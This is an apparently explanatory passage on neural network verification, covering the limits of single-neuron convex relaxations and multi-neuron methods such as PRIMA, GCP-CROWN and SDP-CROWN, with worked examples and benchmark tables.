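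Some verifiers solve a dual problem instead. A dual method drops the equations that link the layers and, for each one, adds to the objective the difference between its two sides times a multiplier. A real run of the network satisfies every equation, so the added terms are zero and the maximum of the new problem is a sound upper bound for any multipliers. The method then looks for the multipliers that make this bound lowest.

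Wong and Kolter's method computes bounds from the dual of the relaxed problem. Salman and colleagues prove that the optimum of this dual equals the optimum of the relaxed problem, so the dual can never give a tighter bound. For ReLU networks, the relaxed problem is a linear program (LP), and this equality is the classical strong duality of LPs. The theorem extends it to curved bounds, such as those for tanh, as long as their slopes stay finite.

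In 2018, Dvijotham and colleagues proposed applying Lagrange multipliers to the original problem, with the true activation functions instead of a relaxation. The second theorem shows that this gives the same bound as the best single-neuron relaxation, so keeping the true activation functions does not tighten it.

The running example shows why. To bound f = a1 + a2 − x1 from above, keep both ReLUs exact, drop the equations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, and set both prices to 1/2. This adds (x1 + x2 − z1)/2 and (x1 − x2 − z2)/2 to the objective. The inputs cancel, and what remains is

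ReLU(z1) − z1/2 + ReLU(z2) − z2/2 = (|z1| + |z2|)/2.

Nothing links z1 and z2 any more, so each can go to an end of its range [−2, 2], and the maximum is 2. With prices p1 and p2, the bound is

|p1 + p2 − 1| + |p1 − p2| + 2·max(p1, 1 − p1) + 2·max(p2, 1 − p2).

The last two terms are each at least 1, so the bound is at least 2 for any choice of dual variables. The triangle LP also gives 2, and the true maximum is 1.

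The same thing happens in any network. For fixed Lagrange multipliers, the objective can be optimized separately over each neuron's point (z, a), and each neuron's contribution is linear in z and a. A linear function has the same maximum on a curve as on the curve's convex hull, so a method that keeps the exact ReLU gives no tighter a bound than one that uses the triangle. The proof requires that no two activations in a layer share an input, which is true of ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, but not of max-pooling with overlapping windows.

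### The verifiers and the networks

Salman and colleagues compared three verifiers that use the same framework but require increasing amounts of computation. The first was Wong and Kolter's method. The second took its ReLU input ranges from that method but solved the final LPs exactly. The third also used LPs to compute the ranges, so its bounds are the tightest that single-neuron relaxations can give.

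Two other methods showed how far that limit was from the true value. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that repeatedly moves an input in the direction that raises the loss and returns it to the box whenever it leaves. Mixed-integer programs can give exact answers, and each could run for up to one hour.

The networks were fully connected or convolutional, had one to nine hidden layers, and classified MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Some were trained normally, some were trained adversarially on examples found by PGD, and some were given certified training with Wong and Kolter's bounds in the loss.

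The LPs ran on the open-source solver ECOS. If solving the roughly 100 million LPs took most of the 22 CPU-years, each took about seven seconds on average. LPs for robustly trained networks tended to be slower, possibly because the implementation did not simplify stable neurons.

### How many images each method could prove robust

The first experiment measured robust error on MNIST, the share of test images for which some input in the box gets a wrong label. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, because it may miss failures. A verifier gives an upper bound, because it may fail to prove that an image is robust. The networks had two hidden layers of 100 neurons, except for one with a single layer of 500. All values except ε are percentages:

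| Training | ε | Ordinary test error | PGD attack | Mixed-integer programs | All LPs | Wong–Kolter bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.03 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
| Adversarial | 0.05 | 1.6 | 6.1 | 6.1 to 11.4 | 23.3 | 33.1 |
| Adversarial | 0.1 | 3.3 | 15.9 | 16.3 to 34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| Adversarial, one layer | 0.1 | 4.2 | 11.5 | 14.4 to 30.8 | 60.1 | 67.5 |
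| Ordinary | 0.02 | 2.1 | 10.1 | 10.2 to 13.5 | 26.4 | 35.1 |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 2.1 | 20.4 | 20.4 to 48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| Ordinary | 0.05 | 2.1 | 53.4 | 53.4 to 94.0 | 98.0 | 99.4 |
| Certified | 0.1 | 4.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |
| Certified | 0.2 | 15.7 | 33.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 | 41.7 |
| Certified | 0.3 | 39.2 | 57.3 | 59.9 | 60.2 | 66.9 |
| Certified | 0.4 | 68.0 | 81.9 | 83.2 | 83.6 | 87.9 |

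The mixed-integer column contains ranges where some programs ran out of time. The true robust error lies somewhere in the range.

In the third row, Wong and Kolter's bounds proved 29% of the images robust, and solving the relaxed problem exactly with the full set of LPs raised this to 38%. The mixed-integer programs proved 66% robust. So for at least 27% of the images, the network is robust but no relaxation in the framework can prove it.

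The one-layer network isolates the second cause because its ranges are exact from the start. The 7 points that the LPs gained there therefore came from the final LPs alone, and the remaining gap of at least 29 points came from relaxing each of the 500 neurons separately.

After certified training, the proportions are different. At ε = 0.3, Wong and Kolter's bounds were 7.0 points above the exact answer, and the LPs removed all but 0.3 points of that gap. The original bounds were therefore loose mainly because of how Wong and Kolter's method solved the relaxed problem. But the network misclassifies 39% of unchanged images, so the tight bound has little practical value. At ε = 0.1, where the ordinary error is 4.1%, the LPs removed just over a quarter of the gap.

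### Certified radius against attack radius

The second experiment searched for the largest ε at which each verifier could still prove that the label stays the same, and the smallest ε at which PGD could change it. The true limit for an image lies between the two values. The LPs were so slow that Salman and colleagues used only ten images from each dataset. These are averages for a selection of the networks:

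| Network | Training | Wong–Kolter radius | All LPs | PGD attack | Attack ÷ LPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0150 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 | 2.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.0734 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 | 1.8 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | Certified | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 | 1.4 |
| MNIST, four convolutional layers | Ordinary | 0.0061 | 0.0088 | 0.0433 | 4.9 |
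| MNIST, nine layers of 500 | Adversarial | 0.0208 | 0.0285 | 0.1295 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Ordinary | 0.0075 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 | 2.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Adversarial | 0.0243 | 0.0276 | 0.0379 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | Certified | 0.0673 | 0.0778 | 0.1570 | 2.0 |

On MNIST, the attack's radius was 1.5 to 5 times the certified one after ordinary or adversarial training, and at most about 1.5 times after certified training. Salman and colleagues give a range of 1.5 to 2 for CIFAR-10, although the averages in their results run from 1.4 to 2.4. Certified training did not consistently narrow the gap on CIFAR-10. The gap could be large even before training, with ratios between 1.9 and 4.5 for networks with random weights.

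Across all the trained networks, solving the full set of LPs closed between 5% and 29% of the gap between Wong and Kolter's radius and the attack's. In the deeper networks, most of this gain came from better ranges. For the nine-layer network in the table, solving only the final LPs raised the radius from 0.0208 to 0.0220, and adding LPs for the ranges raised it to 0.0285. Fixed ranges from a weak method therefore reduced precision more than solving the last step approximately did, but both losses were small compared with the remaining gap.

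These radii are less conclusive than the robust errors. Ten images are a small sample, and a stronger attack might succeed at a smaller radius, which would shrink the gap even with the same verifier. The search for the LP radius was also coarse. Its tolerance was 5% of Wong and Kolter's radius, and on several networks the LP radius is exactly 5% above theirs. These weaknesses don't affect the comparison with mixed-integer programs, which shows that the relaxation fails to verify images that are certainly robust.

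### Which methods the limit covers

The theorems apply to any verifier that relaxes each ReLU using only its own pre-activation and activation, no matter how it solves the resulting problem. α-CROWN appeared later, but the limit covers it too when it runs without case splits.

The limit does not apply to case splits, and the mixed-integer results already show what splitting can add, since those programs start from the same triangles. Relaxations can also avoid the limit by constraining several neurons jointly or, as in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, by relaxing a ReLU together with the affine function before it. However, Mao and colleagues prove that multi-neuron relaxations have a limit of their own.

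The experiment used networks from 2019, and the size of the gap depends on the network and its training. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) also reports a large gap for the full LP procedure on a newer MNIST network, which was trained to be insensitive to small input changes. For changes of Euclidean distance up to 1, the LPs proved 9% of 200 images robust, while the attack failed to change the label of 54%. *(DNN)^2* (2026) still describes the barrier as inherent to fast verifiers based on LP relaxations.

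### No network computes a maximum with exact triangle bounds

The experiment does not show whether rewriting a network could avoid the problem, as clipping does for the running example on the box [−1, 1] × [−1, 1]. Baader and colleagues prove that no rewriting works on every box, even for a function as simple as max(x, y). Every finite ReLU network that computes this function has some input box on which the triangle relaxation gives a wrong minimum or maximum.

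The result is surprising because the exact range is easy to compute. The maximum never decreases as either input grows, so its values at two corners of the box give the range.

Their proof narrows any such network down to a single case:

1. A finite network has finitely many linear pieces. Somewhere on the diagonal x = y there is therefore a point with a small box around it in which every ReLU either keeps its state or switches exactly on the diagonal.
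2. Inside that box, all the unstable ReLUs switch at the same place, so a linear term plus one multiple of ReLU(x − y) can replace them, layer by layer. These replacements never loosen the triangle bounds.
3. The only function of this form that equals the maximum is y + ReLU(x − y). If the triangle is inexact for this network, it is also inexact for the original one.

On the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], x − y ranges over [−1, 1], and the chord gives

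y + ReLU(x − y) ≤ y + (x − y + 1)/2 = (x + y + 1)/2.

This reaches 3/2 at x = y = 1, where the true maximum is 1.

The running example takes the same form near its diagonal. If both inputs lie within r of 1/2, with r below 1/2, the first neuron is always on, and the network computes x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2). The true range is [1/2 − r, 1/2 + r], while the LP gives [1/2 − r, 1/2 + 2r]. For r = 0.1, the LP's upper bound is 0.7, while the true maximum is 0.6. Clipping to [0, 1] no longer helps, because the clipping ReLUs are stable on this range. A smaller box reduces the absolute error, but the LP's range stays 1.5 times as wide as the true range.

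The difficulty disappears when there is only one input. If x1 is fixed at 0, the running example becomes ReLU(x2) + ReLU(−x2) = |x2|. For x2 in [−1, 1], the two chords are (x2 + 1)/2 and (1 − x2)/2, which add up to 1, the true maximum. Baader and colleagues prove that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be represented by a network whose triangle bounds are exact on every interval.

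The impossibility result applies only to exact bounds. The earlier approximation theorem for interval arithmetic also holds for the tighter triangle relaxation, so some network approximates the maximum with bounds arbitrarily close to exact. But a verifier usually has to analyze a given network.

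## Constraints on several neurons at once

By adding constraints that link several neurons, a verifier can get past the single-neuron limit that Salman and colleagues measured, even when the network cannot be rewritten.

### A joint constraint for the running example

In f(x) = a1 + a2 − x1, the pre-activations z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2 fill only the diamond |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2. The two chords ignore this and add up to a1 + a2 ≤ 2 + (z1 + z2)/2. Over the diamond, a stronger constraint holds:

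a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2.

Checking the four corners is enough to prove the constraint, because the left side minus the right side is a convex function of z1 and z2, and a convex function on a polygon is largest at a corner. At (2, 0) and (0, 2) both sides equal 2, and at (−2, 0) and (0, −2) both equal 0. Since (z1 + z2)/2 = x1, the constraint gives the exact bound f ≤ 1, while the triangle LP gave 2.

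The constraint does not hold everywhere on the square of input ranges, because at (2, 2) the left side is 4 and the right side is 3. A method can therefore derive it only by using information about how z1 and z2 vary together.

No other upper constraint is needed for this pair. The axes cut the diamond into four triangles, and both ReLUs are linear on each. The convex hull of all the points (z1, z2, a1, a2) therefore has five corners: (2, 0, 2, 0), (0, 2, 0, 2), (−2, 0, 0, 0), (0, −2, 0, 0) and the origin. Every point of the hull is a weighted sum of these corners in exactly one way, with weights a1/2, a2/2, (a1 − z1)/2, (a2 − z2)/2 and 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 − a1 − a2. As with the triangle, each weight must be non-negative. The first four weights give the lower constraints, and the fifth gives the joint one. Both chord constraints follow from these five inequalities. For example, combining the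 joint constraint with a2 ≥ z2/2 gives a1 ≤ 1 + z1/2.

### Hulls of small groups: k-ReLU and PRIMA

Computing such a hull for a whole layer is infeasible, because the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. A method called k-ReLU, published in 2019, instead computes hulls for groups of at most k unstable neurons in the same layer. Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021), in *PRIMA*, made the hull computation much faster, so that a verifier can use far more groups. PRIMA, their system, has four steps:

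1. **Choose groups.** Divide the layer's unstable neurons into sets of, say, 100, and pick overlapping groups of three from each set.
2. **Enclose each group's pre-activations.** Find an upper limit for every sum of them with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. This gives 3^k − 1 limits, or 8 for a pair and 26 for a group of three.
3. **Compute the hull** of the pre-activations and activations together.
4. **Add the constraints** from all groups to the LP for the network.

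In the running example, the second step gives the exact diamond, because z1 + z2 = 2·x1 and z1 − z2 = 2·x2 both lie in [−2, 2].

PRIMA carries out the third step one activation at a time. In the running example, it cuts the diamond at z1 = 0, then cuts each half at z2 = 0. In the left half, where z1 ≤ 0, it sets a2 = z2 on the upper piece and a2 = 0 on the lower one. The hull of these two pieces satisfies a2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2. Similarly, the right half gives a2 ≤ 1 + (z2 − z1)/2. PRIMA then adds a1, which is 0 on the left and z1 on the right. Both inequalities become a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2, which therefore holds for the hull of the two halves.

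PRIMA works up through the dimensions, which keeps each hull small, while k-ReLU solves the whole problem in 2k dimensions at once. PRIMA also may compute approximate hulls. It converts each polytope to its dual, in which constraints become corners and the hull of two polytopes becomes an intersection. To save time, it adds all the constraints of one polytope to the other in a single step, which can miss some corners of the intersection. A missed corner in the dual is a missing constraint in the original space, so the result may be larger than the true hull but is still sound. The method is exact in up to three dimensions.

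Computing the exact hull for a group of four ReLUs takes several minutes, while PRIMA computes an approximate one in less than 50 milliseconds. Müller and colleagues nevertheless found that many groups of three worked better than fewer, larger groups.

### One ReLU bounded in terms of all its inputs

Grouping unstable neurons has no effect when a layer has only one. For example, the network y + ReLU(x − y), which computes max(x, y), has one unstable neuron on the box [0, 1] × [0, 1], so k-ReLU gives the same upper bound as the triangle relaxation, 3/2.

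A different construction gives the exact bound, 1. In *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, Tjandraatmadja and colleagues relax the ReLU together with the affine function before it, a = ReLU(w·x + b), where each input x_i has a known range. Their constraints bound a using each input separately, whereas the chord uses only the pre-activation.

Let L_i be the end of x_i's range where w_i x_i is smallest, and H_i the other end. Start with every input at H_i, then move some inputs, the set I, to L_i, so that the pre-activation falls to a value p that is still at least 0. Choose one more input h whose move to L_h would make the pre-activation negative. Every such choice gives a valid constraint:

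a ≤ Σ w_i(x_i − L_i) + p(x_h − L_h)/(H_h − L_h), with the sum over the inputs in I.

For ReLU(x − y), the ends L are x = 0 and y = 1. Moving x first gives a ≤ x, and moving y first gives a ≤ 1 − y. The second constraint limits the network's output to at most y + (1 − y) = 1. The chord, (x − y + 1)/2, is the average of these two upper bounds, so it is weaker than the two together.

Together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ w·x + b, these constraints describe the convex hull of the unit over its input box. But they don't improve the upper bound in the running example, where they give a1 ≤ 1 + x1, a1 ≤ 1 + x2, a2 ≤ 1 + x1 and a2 ≤ 1 − x2. At the origin these still allow a1 = a2 = 1, so the bound on f stays at 2. The error comes from the two neurons reaching their upper limits together, which only a constraint on both can exclude.

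A neuron with d non-zero weights can have as many as ⌈d/2⌉ times "d choose ⌈d/2⌉" such constraints, which is 2 for d = 2 and about 5 × 10^30 for d = 100. A verifier can't list them all, but it can quickly find the one that a given LP solution violates most. It sorts the inputs by how far each has moved from L_i towards H_i, as a fraction of the range, and adds them to I in that order until it reaches the input h that would make the pre-activation negative. A refinement avoids the full sort and takes time proportional to d.

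In the running example, the triangle relaxation allows a1 = 1 at the input (1, −1), where the true activation is 0. Since x2 is at its lower bound there, it is added to I first, which brings the pre-activation to 0. Moving x1 to its lower bound as well would bring the pre-activation to −2, so h is x1. The resulting constraint is a1 ≤ 1 + x2. At this input it gives a1 ≤ 0, which excludes a1 = 1.

Tjandraatmadja and colleagues built two verifiers on this search. OptC2V solves the triangle LP, adds the most violated constraint for every earlier neuron and solves again, repeating this for three rounds. FastC2V needs no solver. After an ordinary DeepPoly pass, it follows the linear bounds forwards from the worst input to recover a value for every neuron. Wherever that value violates one of the new constraints, FastC2V replaces the chord with that constraint, then repeats the back-substitution.

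The LP relaxation of an earlier mixed-integer formulation by Ross Anderson, Joey Huchette and colleagues gives the same hull. However, the formulation uses an extra variable for each neuron, and it is not clear how to include that variable in back-substitution.

### What the constraints add on test networks

The two papers tested the same ordinarily trained MNIST networks on the first 1,000 test images, with ε = 0.026 for layers of 100 neurons and ε = 0.015 for layers of 200. The table shows how many images each method proved robust and its average time per image. The verifier kPoly uses k-ReLU constraints.

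| Method | 5 layers of 100 | 8 layers of 100 | 5 layers of 200 | 8 layers of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 182 (1.4 s) | 292 (2.4 s) | 259 (5.6 s) |
| Triangle LPs for every range | 201 (51 s) | 223 (386 s) | 344 (218 s) | 307 (2,825 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (9 s) | 269 (19 s) | 477 (25 s) | 392 (57 s) |
| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 384 (759 s) | 601 (403 s) | 528 (3,451 s) |
| kPoly | 441 (307 s) | 369 (171 s) | 574 (187 s) | 506 (464 s) |
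| PRIMA | 510 (159 s) | 428 (301 s) | 690 (224 s) | 624 (395 s) |
| Images that an attack failed to change | 842 | 820 | 901 | 911 |

FastC2V proved more images robust than the full set of triangle LPs on all four networks, and took between a fiftieth and a sixth of the time. So a method can exceed the single-neuron limit with back-substitution alone. PRIMA proved about twice as many images robust as the LPs did, but hundreds of images remain undecided on every network.

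PRIMA's lead over OptC2V comes only partly from joint constraints, because on these networks PRIMA also tightened the input ranges with LPs, and with mixed-integer programs in the second ReLU layer. The comparison with kPoly is fairer because PRIMA and kPoly used a similar setup. The times come from different machines.

On larger convolutional networks, the main alternative was branch and bound. Müller and colleagues compared PRIMA with β-CROWN, a branch-and-bound method that splits ReLUs into cases and runs on a GPU, using 100 CIFAR-10 images per network. On a network with 6,244 neurons, PRIMA proved 57 images robust in 88 seconds each, and β-CROWN proved 43 in 220 seconds each. On a network with 16,634 neurons, β-CROWN proved 46 and PRIMA proved 43.

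PRIMA also bounds the steering angle that a driving network with 107,000 neurons computes from a camera image. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, the proved range was on average 16.5 degrees wide with PRIMA and 19.6 degrees wide with the GPU version of DeepPoly. But PRIMA was much slower, taking 130 seconds per image at 1/255, compared with 1.6 seconds for the GPU version.

### Cutting planes inside back-substitution

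PRIMA and OptC2V both need an LP solver to use their constraints. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced GCP-CROWN, a method that can include any linear constraint in back-substitution.

A cutting plane, or cut, is a constraint that every solution of a mixed-integer program satisfies but some solutions of its LP relaxation violate. The joint constraint in the running example is a cut. Its slack, 1 + (z1 + z2)/2 − a1 − a2, is never negative on a real run of the network, so adding a multiple of it to the output keeps an upper bound sound. For every β ≥ 0,

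f ≤ a1 + a2 − x1 + β(1 + (z1 + z2)/2 − a1 − a2).

The verifier then back-substitutes from the right-hand side as usual. For β between 0 and 1, the activations have the positive coefficient 1 − β, so the chords apply and the bound is 2 − β. For β above 1, the coefficient is negative, so the lower lines apply, and with slopes of 1/2 the bound is β. The best choice is β = 1, which gives the exact bound, 1.

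GCP-CROWN gives each cut its own multiplier and tunes the multipliers and the slopes α together by gradient steps. As with tuning the slopes alone, the search can stop at any time and the bound is still sound.

A cut may involve pre-activations and activations from any layers, as well as the on/off variables δ of the mixed-integer program. Ordinary back-substitution has no place for δ, because the chord has already eliminated it. GCP-CROWN therefore goes back to the two constraints behind the chord, a ≤ uδ and a ≤ z − l(1 − δ). Suppose that the backward pass reaches a neuron whose activation has a positive coefficient c, and the cuts contribute −qδ. Combining the two constraints so that δ cancels gives

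ca − qδ ≤ m(z − l), with m = (cu − q)/(u − l),

where m must stay between 0 and c. With q = 0, this is c times the chord. A cut that involves δ thus changes the slope of the neuron's upper line.

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from an ordinary mixed-integer solver with branching turned off. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that these solvers sometimes solved problems on which the fastest neural network verifiers timed out, occasionally without branching. The solver often can't verify a large network itself, but it produces useful cuts quickly. It runs on the CPU while GCP-CROWN does branch and bound on the GPU and uses the cuts as they arrive.

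With these cuts, GCP-CROWN became the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, averaging under 5 seconds per problem. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 verification competition. GCP-CROWN is part of α,β-CROWN, which won the competition in 2022.

BICCOS, a 2024 method by Zhou, Brix and colleagues, derives cuts from branch and bound itself. Suppose the verifier has proved the property for all inputs that turn neuron 1 on and neuron 2 off. Any remaining counterexample must then satisfy δ1 ≤ δ2, and the verifier can add this as a cut everywhere else in the search. The cut excludes some real runs of the network, but none that violate the property. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, point out that these cuts can't improve the first bounds, because they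 exist only after some branching.

### Joint constraints for two or three chosen neurons

Shmuel and Katz's method, from May 2026, tightens the first bounds. To limit the computation, it adds joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time and relaxes each remaining neuron separately.

The method chooses which neurons to group with a rule adapted from branch and bound, which uses a similar score to choose which neuron to split. For each unstable neuron, the method computes linear bounds on the output with the neuron on and with it off, and the score measures the width of the resulting output range. It then selects the layer with the highest total score and groups the two or three highest-scoring neurons in that layer.

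For two neurons, the new constraints have the form

±(a1 − s1 z1) ± (a2 − s2 z2) ≤ t.

The slopes s1 and s2 come from the existing linear bounds, so the method only has to learn t. There are 4 sign patterns for two neurons and 20 for three, because some patterns leave a neuron out. For each pattern, the method computes a sound t by optimising a dual problem, using the constraints it has already learned. It then repeats the computation for every on/off combination of the grouped neurons, using the exact line for each ReLU, and keeps the largest t. This value is sound because every input falls into one of these combinations.

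In the running example, with two plus signs and slopes of 1/2, the left side is a1 + a2 − (z1 + z2)/2. The chords alone give t = 2. In the four cases, the left side equals x1, x2, −x2 and −x1, each of which is at most 1. The method would therefore give t = 1, which makes the joint constraint exact.

Shmuel and Katz added the method to the verifier Marabou, which otherwise uses DeepPoly for its bounds. It replaced only the first bound computation, before any splitting. They also tested a version that groups neighbouring unstable neurons in every layer. The problems asked how far the outputs of fully connected MNIST networks can move, with a limit of 235 minutes each. The table shows the number of problems solved and the average time for those problems:

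| Activations in the network | Problems | DeepPoly only | Two or three neurons | Groups in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 layers of 100 | 100 | 97 (129 s) | 100 (67 s) | 40 (5,003 s) |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 layers of 100 | 100 | 33 (501 s) | 98 (294 s) | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 layers of 28 | 36 | 26 (16 s) | 29 (1,321 s) | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 (6,742 s) | 18 (6,138 s) | 0 |
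| ReLU, products and softmax | 36 | 10 (46 s) | 29 (54 s) | 36 (6,485 s) |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 (19 s) | 27 (22 s) | 18 (50 s) |
| All | 344 | 202 (751 s) | 301 (619 s) | 94 (4,622 s) |

The partial method solved 49% more problems than DeepPoly alone and took 17% less time on average. Two-thirds of the extra problems came from the eight-layer network. On dozens of easy problems, Marabou was faster without the new constraints. Every network uses some activations other than ordinary ReLUs, such as leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. Shmuel and Katz leave a comparison with PRIMA and k-ReLU to future work. Within Marabou, the results therefore support choosing a few neurons over grouping all of them, but they don't show how the method compares with other verifiers.

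### Why the best layer-by-layer hull is still inexact

All these methods compute only some of the possible constraints. Mao and colleagues study the ideal case, in which a verifier computes the exact convex hull of each whole layer over all inputs that the previous layers' constraints allow. With one hidden layer, this relaxation always gives exact output bounds, because a linear function has the same maximum on a set as on its convex hull. With two hidden layers, the bounds can be inexact.

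Their example has two inputs in [−1, 1]. The first hidden layer computes

u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5·x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1| with four more ReLUs. If both first-layer neurons are on, then u1 + u2 = −2·x1 − 1, which is at most 1. The output is then 2 − (u1 + u2), so it is at least 1. If either neuron is off, its own term is already 1. The true minimum is therefore 1.

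The input (−1, −1) gives (u1, u2) = (2, 0), and (−1, 1) gives (0, 2). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1). No input produces (1, 1), but the relaxation has to allow it, and the output there is 0. Constraints on the later layers can't exclude the point, since they never rule out values in earlier layers. The relaxed minimum is therefore at most 0, and it is exactly 0 because a sum of ReLUs with positive weights can't be negative in this relaxation.

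Multiplying the output weights by T makes the error T, so the error can be arbitrarily large. Mao and colleagues prove that such networks exist for every input polytope with more than one point, even when the network has a single input. The relaxed output range can also be arbitrarily many times wider than the true range.

Relaxing several layers together doesn't remove the problem in general. Even if a relaxation computes exact hulls for blocks of 99% of the layers, its error can be arbitrarily large on some networks. Mao and colleagues prove this by inserting layers that pass their inputs on unchanged between the two halves of the example, until no block contains parts of both. Only a hull over the entire network is exact for every network. The result extends to sigmoid and tanh, and they have formalised their proofs in the proof-checking language Lean.

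GCP-CROWN's cuts can link any layers, so this theorem does not limit what they can achieve. In the example, the four second-layer activations always add up to at least 1, and adding that constraint as a single cut would be enough. But that sum is the network's output, so finding the cut is as hard as finding the true minimum.

### Two ways to make the joint relaxation exact

Mao and colleagues describe two ways to obtain exact bounds from the layer-by-layer hull. The first adds neurons that clip the output. If the true range of the output y is [m, n], the network

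m + ReLU(y − m) − ReLU(y − n)

computes the same function on the input set. The first ReLU is never smaller than the second, and it is larger by at most n − m. Both facts are linear constraints on the pair, so they also hold throughout the pair's convex hull. The relaxed output therefore stays within [m, n], however loose the bounds on y were. In the example, m = 1 and n = 2, and the clipped network's relaxed minimum rises from 0 to 1.

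This can't be used for verification because it requires the exact range in advance. It does imply that, for a given input set, every continuous piecewise linear function can be written as a network with exact bounds under the joint relaxation. Mao and colleagues contrast this with the impossibility theorem of Baader and colleagues for single-neuron relaxations, but that theorem is about a single network having exact bounds on every box, while the clipping neurons here are built for one input set. For one fixed box, clipping can make even IBP exact, as it did for the running example. The network y + ReLU(x − y) better illustrates the difference between single-neuron and joint relaxations, because the hull of its single ReLU with both inputs gives exact bounds on every box.

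The second way is to split the input set until each piece has a convex image at every layer. The hull then adds no unreachable points, and the smallest lower bound over the pieces is the true minimum. Three pieces are enough in the example. The point (u1, u2) fills the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2) where the first neuron is off, the segment from (0, 0) to (2, 0) where the first is on and the second is off, and the triangle u1 + u2 ≤ 1 where both are on. None of these sets contains (1, 1), and the minimum on each is 1.

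Mao and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, this procedure needs no more pieces than branch and bound that uses a single-neuron relaxation and splits until every neuron is stable, and that it can need exponentially fewer. For a network that computes the maximum of d numbers between 0 and 1 by comparing them one after another, the single-neuron procedure needs 2^(d−1) pieces and the joint relaxation needs one. For general networks, though, they have no efficient way to find the pieces, and computing the hull of a large layer is already impractical.

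## SDP-CROWN: replacing the box of input ranges

Joint linear constraints cut corners off the box of input ranges, but a box in n dimensions has 2^n corners. SDP-CROWN replaces the box with a ball, a single curved constraint that excludes all the corners. It is designed for cases when inputs may move by a limited Euclidean distance, which the box fits especially badly.

### Geometric loss and functional loss

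Chiu and colleagues divide a layer's error into two parts. Geometric loss occurs when a verifier builds its lines over a larger set than the pre-activations fill. Functional loss occurs when those lines are not the best possible over that set.

α-CROWN's best slopes are exact over its box, so it has no functional loss there, and its error in a single layer is all geometric. In the running example, f(x) = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1, geometric loss accounts for the whole gap between the upper bound of 2 and the true maximum of 1. The mismatch between the box and the true set can grow much larger when there are more neurons.

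### Why a box fits a ball badly

If an image may change by a Euclidean distance of at most ρ, one pixel can change by ρ, or many pixels can change a little, but they cannot all change by ρ. The allowed images form a ball of radius ρ. The smallest box around it extends ρ from the centre in each direction, so for an image with n pixels, the box's corners are √n·ρ from the centre. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, this is 28 times the radius of the ball.

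Back-substitution can minimise its final linear function over the ball itself. The bound loosens earlier, when the verifier builds each chord from one neuron's range, because the chords together then hold over the whole box.

*SDP-CROWN* illustrates this with two neurons whose pre-activations fill the disc z1² + z2² ≤ 1. Both ranges are [−1, 1], and the chords add up to

a1 + a2 ≤ (z1 + z2)/2 + 1.

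Since ReLU(z) − z/2 = |z|/2, the constant only needs to equal the maximum of (|z1| + |z2|)/2. This maximum is 1 over the square, reached at the corners, and 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 over the disc. With the smaller constant, the upper bound on a1 + a2 falls from 1.71 to 1.41, which is the exact maximum. For n neurons, the constants are n/2 for the box and √n/2 for the ball, so the ball's is smaller by a factor of √n. The paper proves that this is the largest possible improvement in the constant for a ball centred at zero.

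The bound in the running example tightens in the same way if the inputs fill the unit disc. The pre-activations then fill a disc of radius √2, because z1² + z2² = 2(x1² + x2²). The chords give f ≤ √2, while the disc gives f ≤ 1, the true maximum. This tighter bound comes from the inequality a1 + a2 ≤ 1 + (z1 + z2)/2, which is the joint constraint that PRIMA finds by computing a hull.

### One extra parameter per layer

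SDP-CROWN computes the smaller constant with a multiplier λ. For any λ above 0,

|z| ≤ λz² + 1/(4λ),

because the right side minus the left side is a square. Adding this inequality for both neurons and using z1² + z2² ≤ 1 gives

(|z1| + |z2|)/2 ≤ (λ + 1/(2λ))/2.

The bound is 0.75 for λ = 1 and reaches its minimum, 0.71, at λ = 1/√2. Every positive λ gives a sound bound, so the verifier can tune λ by gradient steps together with the slopes α.

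The general theorem covers a ball with any centre ẑ and radius ρ. If c holds the coefficients of the activations and g the slopes of the linear bound, then c·ReLU(z) ≥ g·z + h holds on the ball for

h = −½[λ(ρ² − ‖ẑ‖²) + ‖φ‖²/λ], where φ_i = min(c_i − g_i − λẑ_i, g_i + λẑ_i, 0).

SDP-CROWN takes g from α-CROWN and replaces only the constant. The matrix products of back-substitution stay the same, and each layer adds one parameter.

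The method also needs a ball for each layer. Its centre is the layer's pre-activation for the original input. For the radius, the verifier multiplies ρ by the spectral norm of each weight matrix up to that layer, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. ReLUs never increase the distance between two points. (The paper's printed formula for the centre leaves out the ReLUs, which is sound only where they change nothing.)

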